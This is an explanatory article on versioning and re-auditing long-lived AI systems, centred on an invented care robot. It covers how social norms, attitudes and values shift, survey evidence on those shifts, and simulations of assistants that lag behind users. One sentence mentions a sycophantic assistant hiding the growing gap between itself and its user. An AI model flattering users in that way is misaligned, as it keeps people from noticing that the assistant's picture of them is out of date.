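# Versioning and re-auditing deployed AI models as social norms change

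## Norms, versions and audits over a machine's working life

AI systems stay in use for years, while people's views about what is polite, private or fair keep changing. Versioning means keeping an exact record of which model is running, under which instructions and on which hardware. Re-auditing means assessing the system's conduct again once it is in use. Both help engineers catch faults, but they are harder to apply when a machine does what its makers intended and people no longer like it. This is most likely to happen with cars, household robots and care robots, because a machine with a body may work for more than a decade, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

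In an invented case, a nursing home in a European town installs a care robot in 2026 and plans to run it until 2038. The robot has wheels, an arm, a camera and a language model for conversation. It fetches things, reminds residents to take their medicine and steadies them as they stand up. Before it starts work, the staff, residents and families agree on how it should behave. It calls residents by their first names. Its camera stays on while visitors are in the room, because falls happen then too. Every evening it sends a relative a short summary of the resident's day, including who visited. Nobody at the home finds this odd in 2026, but someone who moves in in 2035 will have had no say in it.

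### How long the machines last

The twelve years in that example come from factories. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's statistics body, estimates how many industrial robots are in use by assuming that each one works for 12 years. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) cites a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000, which suggested that 12 years was cautious and 15 might be more accurate. Tax schedules in Germany and the United States write robots off over five or six years, which Müller thinks is too short because owners can refurbish them. Cheap robots, however, may last less than five years. The 12-year figure is therefore a convention based on limited, 25-year-old evidence, and a care robot could last much longer or much less.

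Cars last longer, and battery-electric cars in Great Britain now last an average of 18.4 years, about the same as petrol cars, according to LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025). The figure is an estimate because few modern electric cars have been on the road that long. The underlying paper, *The closing longevity gap between battery electric vehicles and internal combustion vehicles* (2025), reports that early electric models were less reliable than petrol and diesel cars but newer ones have caught up.

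American figures usually give the average age of the cars now on the road, rather than their lifespan. That age was 12.8 years in S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), and it reached 13 for the first time in 2026, according to a Korean-language report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). A lifespan ends only when nobody uses the product any more, as the European Environment Agency's *Product lifespans monitoring trends* makes clear. S&P Global Mobility also reports that owners scrap about 4.5% of the fleet each year, which in a fleet of constant size would mean an average life of roughly 22 years (1 divided by 0.045).

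The robot vacuum, the one robot already common in homes, wears out sooner than a plain corded vacuum. EEA's *Evolution in average lifespans of household appliances* puts its lifespan at about five and a half years, compared with ten for corded models and about four and a half for cordless uprights.

Language models are replaced faster than any of these except the cheapest hardware. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, about 25 months later. At that pace, the care robot would outlast five successive models. Its owner can keep running the 2026 model long after the model's maker has replaced it, or can install new models in the same robot several times. Either choice requires knowing what people at the home expect of the robot and when they came to expect it.

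### Norms, attitudes, values and laws

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They found that the literature used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the thing to align with. That may do no harm in a laboratory, but the distinctions start to matter over a machine's 12-year working life, because values, goals and preferences can change separately.

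A social norm is an informal, shared rule about appropriate behaviour in a situation, which people uphold through approval and disapproval. An attitude is what one individual favours or disfavours. Values are more general, and *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes them as beliefs about what is good or desirable, such as privacy or safety. It counts values supported by moral reasons as moral values. *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance* (Steinert, 2024) notes that laws, unlike most norms, are written down and enforced by formal sanctions such as fines.

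Suppose that by 2030 most visitors have come to dislike the camera that stays on during visits. Each assumes that everyone else is comfortable with it, so nobody objects, and a visitor who hung a scarf over the lens would feel rude. The norm is still to leave the camera on, even though attitudes have changed. Then a daughter mentions her discomfort at a families' evening, and half the room turns out to agree. Within a month, people expect the staff to switch the camera off when a guest arrives. The norm has changed because people revised their beliefs about what others thought, although nobody's private opinion of the camera changed that evening.

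*Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance. People will very probably follow a norm, whether or not they approve of it, if each believes that the others follow it and think one ought to. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting, which is widespread in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys there show low support for it. In Yemen, by contrast, UNICEF data that Bicchieri cites show 41% support for the practice but a prevalence of 22.6%. An opinion poll is therefore sometimes poor evidence about a norm. To identify the norm, a pollster has to ask people what they think others expect.

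The value behind a practice can change while the practice continues. In 2026 the home keeps the camera on for safety. By 2034 residents may care more about managing without a night attendant, and they may welcome the same camera, under the same rule, because it lets them do so. A legislature could also ban machines from filming in bedrooms while everyone at the home is content with the filming. Van Der Weij and colleagues give a real example of a law that may have changed without a change in values. The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens, which need not mean that animal welfare was a new value, or that Europeans understood it differently or ranked it higher than before.

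### Five kinds of value change

Methods for building values into products tend to treat those values as settled once the design is finished. In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) objected that values can change while a technology is in use, and proposed a taxonomy of the changes. Van Der Weij and colleagues, including van de Poel, later described five kinds of change. The middle column below gives their examples; the right-hand column is invented.

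| What changes | Example | The care robot |
|---|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | Families expect the robot to explain why it acted as it did |
| A known value becomes relevant to a technology | Noise from wind turbines made residents' health a design concern | Staff notice that residents talk to each other less, and start to worry about company |
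| Priorities shift | Car designers who had concentrated on occupants gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | Residents rank being left alone above quick help after a fall |
| A value takes on another meaning | Privacy, once largely a matter of a room of one's own, came to mean control over data | Visitors mind the lens even when it records nothing |
| A value gets a new specification | The EU ban on battery cages changed what animal welfare requires of a hen house | Relatives should still hear news, but weekly |

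The first row has a counterpart in AI. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, gives the example of explainability, which people proposed as a value in response to machine-learning systems whose workings nobody could see. The change in the fourth row can go in both directions. When a few people tried Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, others found it intrusive even when it was collecting nothing, so the older, spatial sense of privacy had not gone away.

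The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Van Der Weij and colleagues concede that the car example could equally count as a new specification of safety. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz would remove the first row, because in his theory, as van de Poel reports it, there are ten universal values and only their relative importance can change. That dispute matters little to whoever maintains the robot. The kinds are useful because they call for different amounts of work. A new specification may need one edited instruction. A new value takes more work, because nobody wrote a test for it in 2026 and the robot will pass the old tests even though they don't cover it.

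Researchers also disagree about whether values can change at all in 12 years. Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, held that cultural values need 50 to 100 years or an extreme shock to change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed change mostly to one generation replacing another. Van de Poel cites studies that found faster change than either theory suggests. Norms can change sooner than values, as with the families' evening. How far they have changed has to be measured.

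### Designing for a change nobody can predict

Van de Poel argues, following the sociologist Raymond Boudon, that no general law governs value change. Researchers can explain particular cases and look for recurring mechanisms, but a mechanism that operated in one case may be absent from the next. A maker in 2026 therefore cannot calculate what people in the home will want in 2035. The 2018 paper proposed three features that make a product easier to live with when future values are unknown, and Van Der Weij and colleagues explain them.

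Adaptability means that someone can change the product's composition or configuration, as when users change an app's settings. For the robot, this would include a way to change its instructions about cameras and first names. Flexibility in use means that people can use the product in more than one way without altering it, as with a thermostat they can adjust by hand. The robot's equivalent might be a shutter that any visitor can slide across the lens without a technician or an update.

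A technically robust product keeps working when circumstances change, but designers may achieve this by giving up adaptability and flexibility, which makes the product harder to adjust when values change. The goal here is value robustness, which means that a design remains "good enough" even if people come to rank, understand or specify their values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that might hold and choosing the design that scores best on average across them.

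Those two formulas can disagree. Suppose three sets of values might hold in 2035, and each design gets an invented score out of ten under each set. A camera that is always on scores 10, 9 and 1, with the 1 coming from people who refuse to have a camera in the room. A camera that turns on only at the sound of a fall scores 6 under all three. The always-on camera has the higher average, 6.7 to 6, but only the fall-activated one is acceptable under every set. For a machine that works in bedrooms, choosing a design that is "good enough" under every set looks like the better rule.

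Steinert argues that maintenance preserves a technology's values along with its hardware, and can also introduce values the designer never intended. A technician who restores the robot's original software after a breakdown also restores its manners from 2026. That can matter beyond the home, since McKinlay and colleagues warn that misaligned systems may reinforce outdated values among the people who use them.

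### Versions, audits and certificates

A version is one identifiable combination of everything that shapes the system's conduct: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its written instructions, its filters, its memory and, in a robot, the control software and hardware. Two robots from the same production line therefore become different versions once each has stored its own memories of its residents. A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights and instructions no longer change. A robot with a frozen model can still go through many versions, because its memory grows and technicians replace its parts.

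In an audit, a system's maker or an outsider assesses the system's conduct against stated criteria. When the criteria concern manners, the auditor needs reference norms, a dated set of human judgments for scoring the robot's conduct. The nursing home can learn very little from a score of 95% unless it knows whom the auditor asked and in what year.

Certification is an official or accredited decision that a product may go on sale or stay in use, whereas an audit only produces findings. The robot's 2026 certificate may therefore remain valid in law even if the robot performs poorly in an audit against the judgments of 2034. Conversely, a legally substantial change to the product can require a new assessment even if residents would never notice the difference.

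### Four things that engineers call drift

Complaints about the robot might double in 2032 for several reasons. Residents may have started using a kind of walking frame that never appeared in the training data, so the robot keeps bumping into it. A patch in March may have made its speech brusque. If the robot learns on the job, years with one deaf resident may have taught it to shout at everybody. Or the norms may have changed, so that the first names that pleased people in 2026 now sound condescending, even though the robot says them the same way as before.

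All four are called drift, and a falling audit score looks much the same in each case. The score depends on the robot's version, the situations it encounters and the reference norms. The new walking frames change the situations, while the patch and the shouting change the version. Only in the case of the first names have the reference norms changed while the robot stayed the same, and someone must then decide whether the robot should change too.

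An operator who has kept the 2026 test scenes and the robot's recorded responses can begin to tell these apart. The operator reruns the old scenes several times, because a language model's replies vary from run to run. If the robot now responds differently, the version has changed, and the record of updates should show whether a patch or the robot's own learning caused the change. If the responses match, the operator can ask a new panel in 2032 to judge them. A clear fall in approval then suggests that the norm has changed, provided that the new panel resembles the old one and judges by what the home expects as well as by personal taste. If approval has not fallen either, the most likely cause is something missing from the old scenes, such as the walking frames.

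Misdiagnosing a problem leads to the wrong repair. More training pictures will not help if residents no longer like being called by their first names. And if a patch has made the robot brusque, an operator who mistakes the effect for a change in residents' preferences may conclude that they no longer want conversation and instruct the robot to talk less.

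## How much attitudes and everyday norms have moved

Everyday manners change slowly, but attitudes towards groups of people, such as gay couples, can change a great deal within a decade. In the United States, several of these attitudes have recently reversed direction. An operator who convenes a new panel in 2032 to judge a robot's conduct should therefore expect far more change on some questions than on others.

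### Manners over 20 years

For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They paired 15 behaviours, such as eating, flirting and crying, with ten situations, such as a bus, a funeral and a job interview. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate each pairing would be. Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from a survey that Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003, so the team could compare answers about 20 years apart in 26 societies.

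People mostly still disapprove of the same behaviours as they did then. In the team's statistical model, the average rating rose by 0.03 points on a scale whose ends are five points apart, so norms became very slightly more permissive overall. Ratings of some behaviours changed more. The table gives average changes across 22 of the societies.

| Behaviour | Change in rating (points) | Countries where the rating rose |
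|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

The larger shifts are unlikely to be noise, because they went the same way almost everywhere. Eriksson and colleagues also asked participants whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly object that it was inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless. Norms became stricter for the behaviours that people found most inconsiderate, as the team had predicted. They also became stricter for the most vulgar ones, where the team had predicted more tolerance. The team suggests that people may now treat vulgarity as a way of hurting others. Cursing doesn't fit that account well, since people rated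 it slightly more acceptable than before.

What people considered appropriate depended far more on the situation than on the society. For an AI model judging manners, recognizing whether an event is a funeral or a party is therefore more useful than knowing the country, and probably more useful than knowing the decade.

### Fifty years in the United States

In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked 555 American adults to rate everyday behaviours that American students had rated in a study published in 1974. Of the 14 behaviours they could compare, most seemed to have become somewhat less acceptable.

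Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the lists of behaviours. The 1974 list included fighting, shouting and belching, whereas Gelfand's included listening to headphones and reading newspapers. Whether norms became "more permissive overall" depends on which behaviours are averaged. Arguing was on both lists, and approval of it has fallen both in the United States and worldwide.

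The American participants also rated how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour was. An index of those four ratings accounted for 64% of the variation in how far approval had moved, although that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 14 behaviours. When the researchers separated nuisance to bystanders from pleasure, only nuisance mattered. They think this is because people change their minds when someone points out that a behaviour disturbs others, but seldom because someone else enjoys it. They predict that approval of loud, aggressive or space-consuming behaviour will fall further.

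If they are right, people may have less patience in 2038 than in 2026 for a bulky robot that talks out loud. The participants did not rate robots, and the closest behaviour on their list may be bringing a dog. They judged it the most space-consuming of the 37 behaviours and rated its appropriateness 3.75 out of 9 on average across 15 situations.

### Measuring attitudes to groups of people

Race, sexuality, age and disability are more contested than everyday norms such as whether it is acceptable to cry on a bus. A monthly record of attitudes on these four topics, going back to 2007, comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers answer questions and take a timed test. The questions measure explicit attitudes, the ones people report. On age, for instance, volunteers rate themselves on a seven-point scale from −3 (a strong preference for old people) to +3 (a strong preference for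 young people), with zero for no preference.

The timed test, called the Implicit Association Test, is meant to detect associations that people may not report. A volunteer sorts faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, young faces share a key with pleasant words and old faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are switched. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 800 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, the score is 100 divided by 250, or 0.4. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference to the average response time.

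Psychologists disagree about what such a score reveals about an individual. Replication Index's *Who is who in social psychology?* (2026) argues that the test has limited validity, is only weakly related to behaviour and cannot justify telling individuals that they hold hidden biases. Researchers who use the test to study trends need only assume that averages over many thousands of people are informative, and there is better evidence for that.

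### A forecast that held and then failed

Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have used these records to track American attitudes in a series of papers. The first, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), covered 4.4 million tests from 2007 to 2016. The fourth, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes: IV* (2022), covered more than 7.1 million, with data through 2020. Explicit bias had fallen on every topic, by 98% for race but only 22% for age. Implicit bias had fallen by 65% for sexuality and 26% for race, but had hardly changed for age, disability and body weight.

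They also made forecasts, using a type of model called ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predicts a series from its own past. The analyst usually starts by replacing each monthly score with its change since the month before. The model then estimates how far each change depends on the previous change and on the previous month's forecasting error. A simple version is:

change this month = drift + a × last month's change + b × last month's error + new error

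Some of the models include drift, which is a constant slope. Other terms account for seasons, since measured bias tends to rise in winter. To forecast, the analyst runs the formula forward with future errors set to zero. Real errors accumulate, so the range of plausible outcomes widens with time. The formula has no terms for elections, epidemics or new laws.

Attitudes from 2017 to 2020 largely followed the forecasts made from the 2007–2016 data, despite the politics of those years. Bias on some topics had risen around 2016, but it was falling again within about a year.

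*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), added data from 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024. Over those four years, both implicit and explicit bias rose on all six of the original topics and on attitudes to transgender people, which the site had begun to test in 2020. Implicit bias about sexuality was forecast to fall by 44% but rose by 9%.

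Some of the percentages in the working paper make the reversal look bigger than it was. Explicit race bias rose by 79%, but only from −0.04 to −0.01 on the seven-point scale. A negative score means a slight average preference for Black people, so bias "rose" by moving closer to neutral. Explicit skin-tone bias rose by 108%, from 0.04 to 0.09. These percentages are large because the starting values were near zero. The 98% fall that brought race bias close to zero by 2020 is easier to interpret.

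The forecasts were partly right. The researchers could compare 12 series with earlier forecasts, and in every one at least 90% of the months stayed inside the forecast's 95% range. But the central line pointed towards less bias on every topic, while actual bias grew. In six of the series, the errors were larger than those of a naive forecast that repeats the previous month's score. An engineer who had planned for the whole range, rather than just the central line, would have been prepared for most of what happened.

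The forecast range can be too wide to plan for. From January 2025, the 95% range for explicit body-weight bias runs from disappearing in about 19 years to doubling in under 12, so a robot with a 12-year life could be working while the bias falls toward zero or while it doubles.

The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Most of the implicit measures changed direction in mid-2020 and most of the explicit ones about a year later. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect a combination of the pandemic, economic insecurity, political polarisation and hostile rhetoric, but they arrived at that explanation afterwards. The narrower causes they tested did not explain the change. For example, anti-gay bias was higher in states that had voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020, but it did not rise faster there. The episode fits van de Poel's warning that no general law governs value change.

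### Same-sex marriage since 1996

Opinion polls offer a check on the volunteers, because pollsters choose their respondents at random. Gallup's American series on same-sex marriage shows one of the largest changes. Support for legal recognition was 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026 (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*). The 44-point rise from 1996 to 2022 averages about 20 points per 12 years.

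The recent fall is less certain than the long rise. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in 2026, with a margin of error of four points. The margin for the difference between two polls of that size is about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), so a six-point drop is only just outside it. The fall is clear among Republicans, whose support in Gallup's polls went from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026.

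The figures by party also show that comparing two dates can hide large changes between them. Lotz (2026), in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, reports that Republican support was 22% in 2004. A pollster who had asked only in 2004 and 2026 would have found a rise of 15 points and missed that support had climbed 33 points and then fallen 18. The 20-year comparison of manners has the same weakness because it rests on only two surveys.

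Over those 22 years, support among Democrats rose from 54% to 87%, and the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 50. The national average therefore doesn't describe either group well. Such opinions could affect small things a care robot does, such as whether it refers to a male resident's spouse as his husband without being told to. Families at two care homes an hour's drive apart might disagree about that more in 2038 than they do now.

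### New people or changed minds

A population's average opinion can change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Researchers call the second process generational replacement, or cohort replacement. They distinguish the two by tracking groups of people born in the same years. Replacement explains the change if the average moves while each group's views stay the same, but if all the groups move together, people are changing their minds.

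Generational replacement changes opinion slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a country's adults die each year and as many young adults take their place, and that 40% of those who die support same-sex marriage, compared with 80% of the newcomers. Support then rises by 0.8 points a year, or about 21 points in 26 years. That is less than half of the 44-point rise in Gallup's series, even with a generous assumption about turnover, so many Americans must have changed their minds.

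Both processes can happen at once. Before 2020, Charlesworth and Banaji most often found that attitudes were changing in every generation, but faster in younger ones.

The distinction matters for forecasting because generational replacement is much easier to predict than people changing their minds. The people who will be 85 in 2038 are 73 now, and pollsters can already ask them what they think, but people who have changed their minds can change them back. Gallup considered both in 2024, when it expected support for same-sex marriage to start growing again sometime in the coming decades, provided that younger adults kept their views and later generations shared them.

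That condition now looks less likely to hold. From 2021 to 2024, younger volunteers on Project Implicit moved towards bias faster than older ones on sexuality and race. The younger volunteers' average implicit score on sexuality rose from 0.02 to 0.07, while the older volunteers' average rose from 0.26 to 0.27. The young are still much closer to neutral, so generational replacement may still lower the overall average, but by less than an estimate made in 2020 would have suggested.

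Generational replacement also happens faster in some settings than in others. Nearly everyone living in the nursing home in 2026 will have died or left by 2038, while the country will have replaced perhaps a fifth of its adults. An 85-year-old resident in 2026 was born in 1941, and one in 2038 will have been born in 1953. In a family house with the same robot, the same couple may still be there, 12 years older. Whatever the national trend, care homes may therefore need to track differences between generations, while families may need to track how their own members' attitudes change.

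### Who answers, and what they answer

Project Implicit's visitors are volunteers. Over the 18 years of the record, about two-thirds were women, around 80% had been to college and the average age was 30. Charlesworth and colleagues weight the data so that each month has the same mix of gender, race, education, age and politics. This makes the months comparable, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of the country or correct for differences that nobody recorded.

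Average bias scores can shift after a news event partly because different people take the test. *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias* (Primbs, Holland and colleagues, 2024) compares White Americans who took an implicit bias test before and after the police killing of George Floyd set off the Black Lives Matter protests. The average implicit score fell from 0.258 in the four weeks before to 0.195 in the four weeks after, then gradually rose as attention faded. But the later test-takers were also more liberal, and their average age was nearly 40, up from 32. When the researchers weighted the two groups to match on age, gender and politics, a smaller fall in implicit bias remained and the fall in explicit bias disappeared.

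The same study provides a reason not to treat attitudes as norms. Some visitors also answered questions about how the average person feels towards Black people. After the protests began, their own measured bias fell, yet they thought that other people felt less warmly than before. Only a few thousand people answered those questions, so the finding is tentative. But it resembles the case of the nursing home's camera, where people's own feelings also differed from what they thought others felt.

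Ratings of appropriateness are closer to norms than attitudes are, because people judge conduct in a particular place. But participants gave their own judgements, and Eriksson and colleagues did not measure how people punish breaches. The participants came from convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half were known to be students, so hardly any can have lived in a nursing home.

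Most of the long-running data series are American. The University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) describes a study, led by Kurdi and Charlesworth, of 1.4 million Project Implicit volunteers in 33 countries, most of them in the northern hemisphere. Explicit bias fell on all five topics, by as much as 43% for sexuality. Implicit results were mixed. Ethical Psychology (2025), which reprints the abstract, reports that implicit bias fell 36% for sexuality, did not change for race and rose 20% for skin tone. The data stop in 2019, before the American reversal, so a home in Europe cannot use them to tell whether attitudes in its own country also reversed.

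### Attitudes to robots

None of these studies asked about robots. Researchers can measure 20 years of change only in things that surveys also asked about 20 years ago. Even mobile phones, which Eriksson and colleagues added to their list in 2023, have no rating from 2000 for comparison.

Polls on robots in general go back a little over a decade. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, found that 70% of people in the EU had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in 2014. The figure fell to 61% in 2017, but by then the question also covered artificial intelligence, so the last drop may partly reflect the new wording. The decline still runs against the common assumption that people warm to a technology as it spreads. These polls are weak evidence of attitudes to robots in care, because somebody who approves of robots in car factories may not want one looking after their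 mother, and all three polls came before chatbots made talking machines ordinary.

### What 12 years might bring

The estimates below scale the average pace of past change to 12 years. They are a guide to how much attitudes and norms might change, but changes from 2021 to 2024 give reason to distrust the estimated direction.

| Type of norm or attitude | Possible change in 12 years |
|---|---|
| Most everyday manners, such as eating, talking and laughing in company | Less than 0.2 points on a six-point scale |
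| Manners that loosened fastest, such as crying and wearing headphones | About 0.3 points more permissive |
| Arguing and flirting | Nearly 0.2 points stricter |
| Reported attitudes to age and disability | 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale |
| Contested moral questions, such as same-sex marriage | About 20 percentage points, with faster swings or reversals inside one political group |
| What a robot may do in a home | Unknown, for lack of a long series |

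The first rows are reassuring for a robot's maker, because a robot that knows in 2026 not to interrupt a funeral will almost certainly still be right in 2038. Contested moral questions are harder. Republican opinion moved nearly 20 points in about four years, and a 20-point shift is enough to turn a minority view into the majority one.

Most of the rules the nursing home agreed on for its robot belong in the last row. No survey in this section measured how people feel about a machine that uses their first name, keeps its camera on during visits or reports each evening on who came. If the home wants to know in 2034 how much opinion on the camera has changed, it will have to ask residents and visitors in 2026.

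## How a fixed model falls behind and can slow change in its users

The care robot's language model will keep applying the norms of about 2026 until somebody changes it, so it will suit the home less well as residents' expectations change. It might also slow down change in the residents themselves, because people can pick up views from a machine they talk to every day. Researchers have used surveys to test whether models fall behind, but the claim that they slow change in their users needs more caution because it rests mostly on equations and simulations.

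### Where a model's norms come from

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text and then adjust it with human ratings. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the second model. Some developers also write a constitution, a set of principles for the model to follow.

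The text, ratings and principles used to train a model all date from before its release. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that neither RLHF nor DPO updates its ratings once the model is in use. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences change over time, so ratings can go out of date even for the people who gave them.

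The effect of old text is easiest to see in models deliberately given old cutoff dates. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model trained on English text from before 1931 and taught to follow instructions with material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, so the manners it learned are about 95 years out of date. A language model then judged its answers during further training, and if that judge was modern, it may have introduced some modern taste. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter with their historical model in *A Language Model from 1913*, limiting its training replies to words found in the historical documents.

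Varnum and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 is no substitute, because later knowledge still leaks into its answers. The care robot has the opposite problem, which is harder, because telling it that the year is 2035 cannot supply norms that nobody had written about in 2026.

### Comparing models with surveys from different years

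The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981, so researchers can use it to test which period's opinions a model matches best. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) took 75 questions that appear in the survey's last three rounds and asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to divide 100% among the possible answers to each. Both models' answers were closest to those from the most recent round. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because raters pass on their current opinions and because more online text comes from recent years. They made this comparison only for countries whose opinions the models already matched fairly well.

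Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, examined the timing more closely. They asked four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) about 40 countries, and placed the models' answers and the survey results on the same two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the question named a country but no year, the models' placements were off by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average.

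The researchers then matched each answer to the survey round it most resembled. For Claude, that round was on average 7.0 years older than the country's latest one. The average gap was 6.0 years for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

Those figures probably exaggerate how far the models trail the latest survey. Errors can make a model look behind the latest round but never ahead of it, because there is no later round to match. Picking rounds at random would select the latest about 30% of the time, and Claude's answers were closest to it for only 36% of countries, so much of Claude's seven-year lag could be noise. But the latest rounds date from 2017 to 2023, so even a model that matched them perfectly would be several years behind in 2026 wherever values had changed since.

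Naming the year in the question made almost no difference. The models also understated change. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median share of the change that a model reproduced ranged from 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen). Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. That is a serious weakness after the recent American reversals. An operator can't rely on the robot's own model to show how the norms around it have changed.

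The recency that Liu and colleagues found may not extend beyond values. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with surveys from 2017 to 2025 that asked security staff about their work, and found weak agreement in every year, with no trend. All these studies also test how a model describes a population, which may differ from how a robot running that model behaves in somebody's bedroom.

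### Users, assistants and a moving environment

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, asked what personal assistants do to people whose surroundings keep changing. In their model, V stands for a user's values and M for the assistant's picture of those values. E stands for the environment, meaning the set of values that would currently serve the user best. Each is a list of numbers (60 of them in the simulations), but a single number is enough to see how the model works. In each time step:

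change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

In the first equation, two influences change the user's values, V. The environment moves them forward at a rate w, which is how fast the user learns from experience, and the assistant pulls them towards its own picture of them, M, at a rate α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they concede that the term is unusual and that α could equally be seen as a kind of influence. In the second equation, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between M and V. Because M always lags behind V, the assistant pulls the user back towards the values they held a little while ago.

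By default, α and λ are both 0.1, w is 0.05 and the environment moves 0.002 per step. It wanders at random in the simulations, but the algebra is simpler if it moves in a straight line. After a while V and M then move at the same speed as E, each a fixed distance behind it, and a few lines of arithmetic give the distances:

- For M to move 0.002 per step, λ × (V − M) must equal 0.002, so M trails V by 0.02.
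- That gap pulls V back by 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 per step.
- V still has to advance by 0.002, so the environment must pull it forward by 0.004. E must therefore be 0.004 ÷ 0.05 = 0.08 ahead.

Without the assistant's influence, the environment would have to supply only 0.002, and the user's lag would be 0.04. The assistant doubles that lag to 0.08. Its picture of the user is 0.10 behind the environment.

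In general, the user's lag is the environment's speed multiplied by (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w). The steps have no calendar length, so nobody can convert 0.08 into years. It is more useful to compare the lag with and without the assistant, whose influence multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. An assistant that learned ten times as fast would add only 10% to the lag instead of doubling it.

The full simulations include the influence of friends and neighbours, but when everybody faces the same environment, this influence doesn't change the average user's path because its effects on different people cancel out.

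At the default settings, the harm is small. The model scores how well someone's values suit the environment as exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between them, and the doubled lag lowers that score only from 0.997 to 0.987. It should concern a designer more that the user would hardly notice. In the model, people use an assistant with probability exp(−5 × (V − M)²), where V is their values and M is the assistant's picture of those values. Use falls as the gap grows, but at a gap of 0.02 the probability is still 99.8%. User and assistant fall behind together while agreeing with each other, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the small gap between them.

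### An assistant that never learns

Unlike those assistants, a frozen one doesn't update its picture of the user, and its effect follows from the first equation alone. Suppose M stays at its 2026 value. The assistant then pulls the user towards 2026 with strength 0.1, while the environment pulls the user towards the present with strength 0.05. These pulls balance one third of the way from M to E, since 0.05 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05) is one third, so the balance point moves one unit for every three the environment moves.

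The user's values therefore move at a third of the environment's speed, and the gap between them keeps growing. Over 300 steps the environment moves 0.60 and the user about 0.20, which leaves the user 0.40 behind, five times as far as with the learning assistant. By then the score for how well the user's values fit has dropped to 0.72.

Many real systems will fall between the two, with a frozen model and a growing memory. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar extension, in which a fixed constitution pulls on M while M also learns from the user. They use it to show that a constitution can draw different groups towards the same values. The constitution also slows users down when the environment is moving. If it pulls on M at the same rate as the assistant learns, 0.1, the user moves at half the environment's speed.

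The table compares the four cases, with everything starting from the same point and the constitution, where there is one, fixed there.

| Assistant | User's speed compared with the environment's | Distance behind after 300 steps | Distance left long after a sudden shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | Same | 0.04 | 0 |
| Learns from the user | Same | 0.08 | 0 |
| Learns, with a fixed constitution | One half | 0.31 | 0.40 |
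| Frozen | One third | 0.40 | 0.53 |

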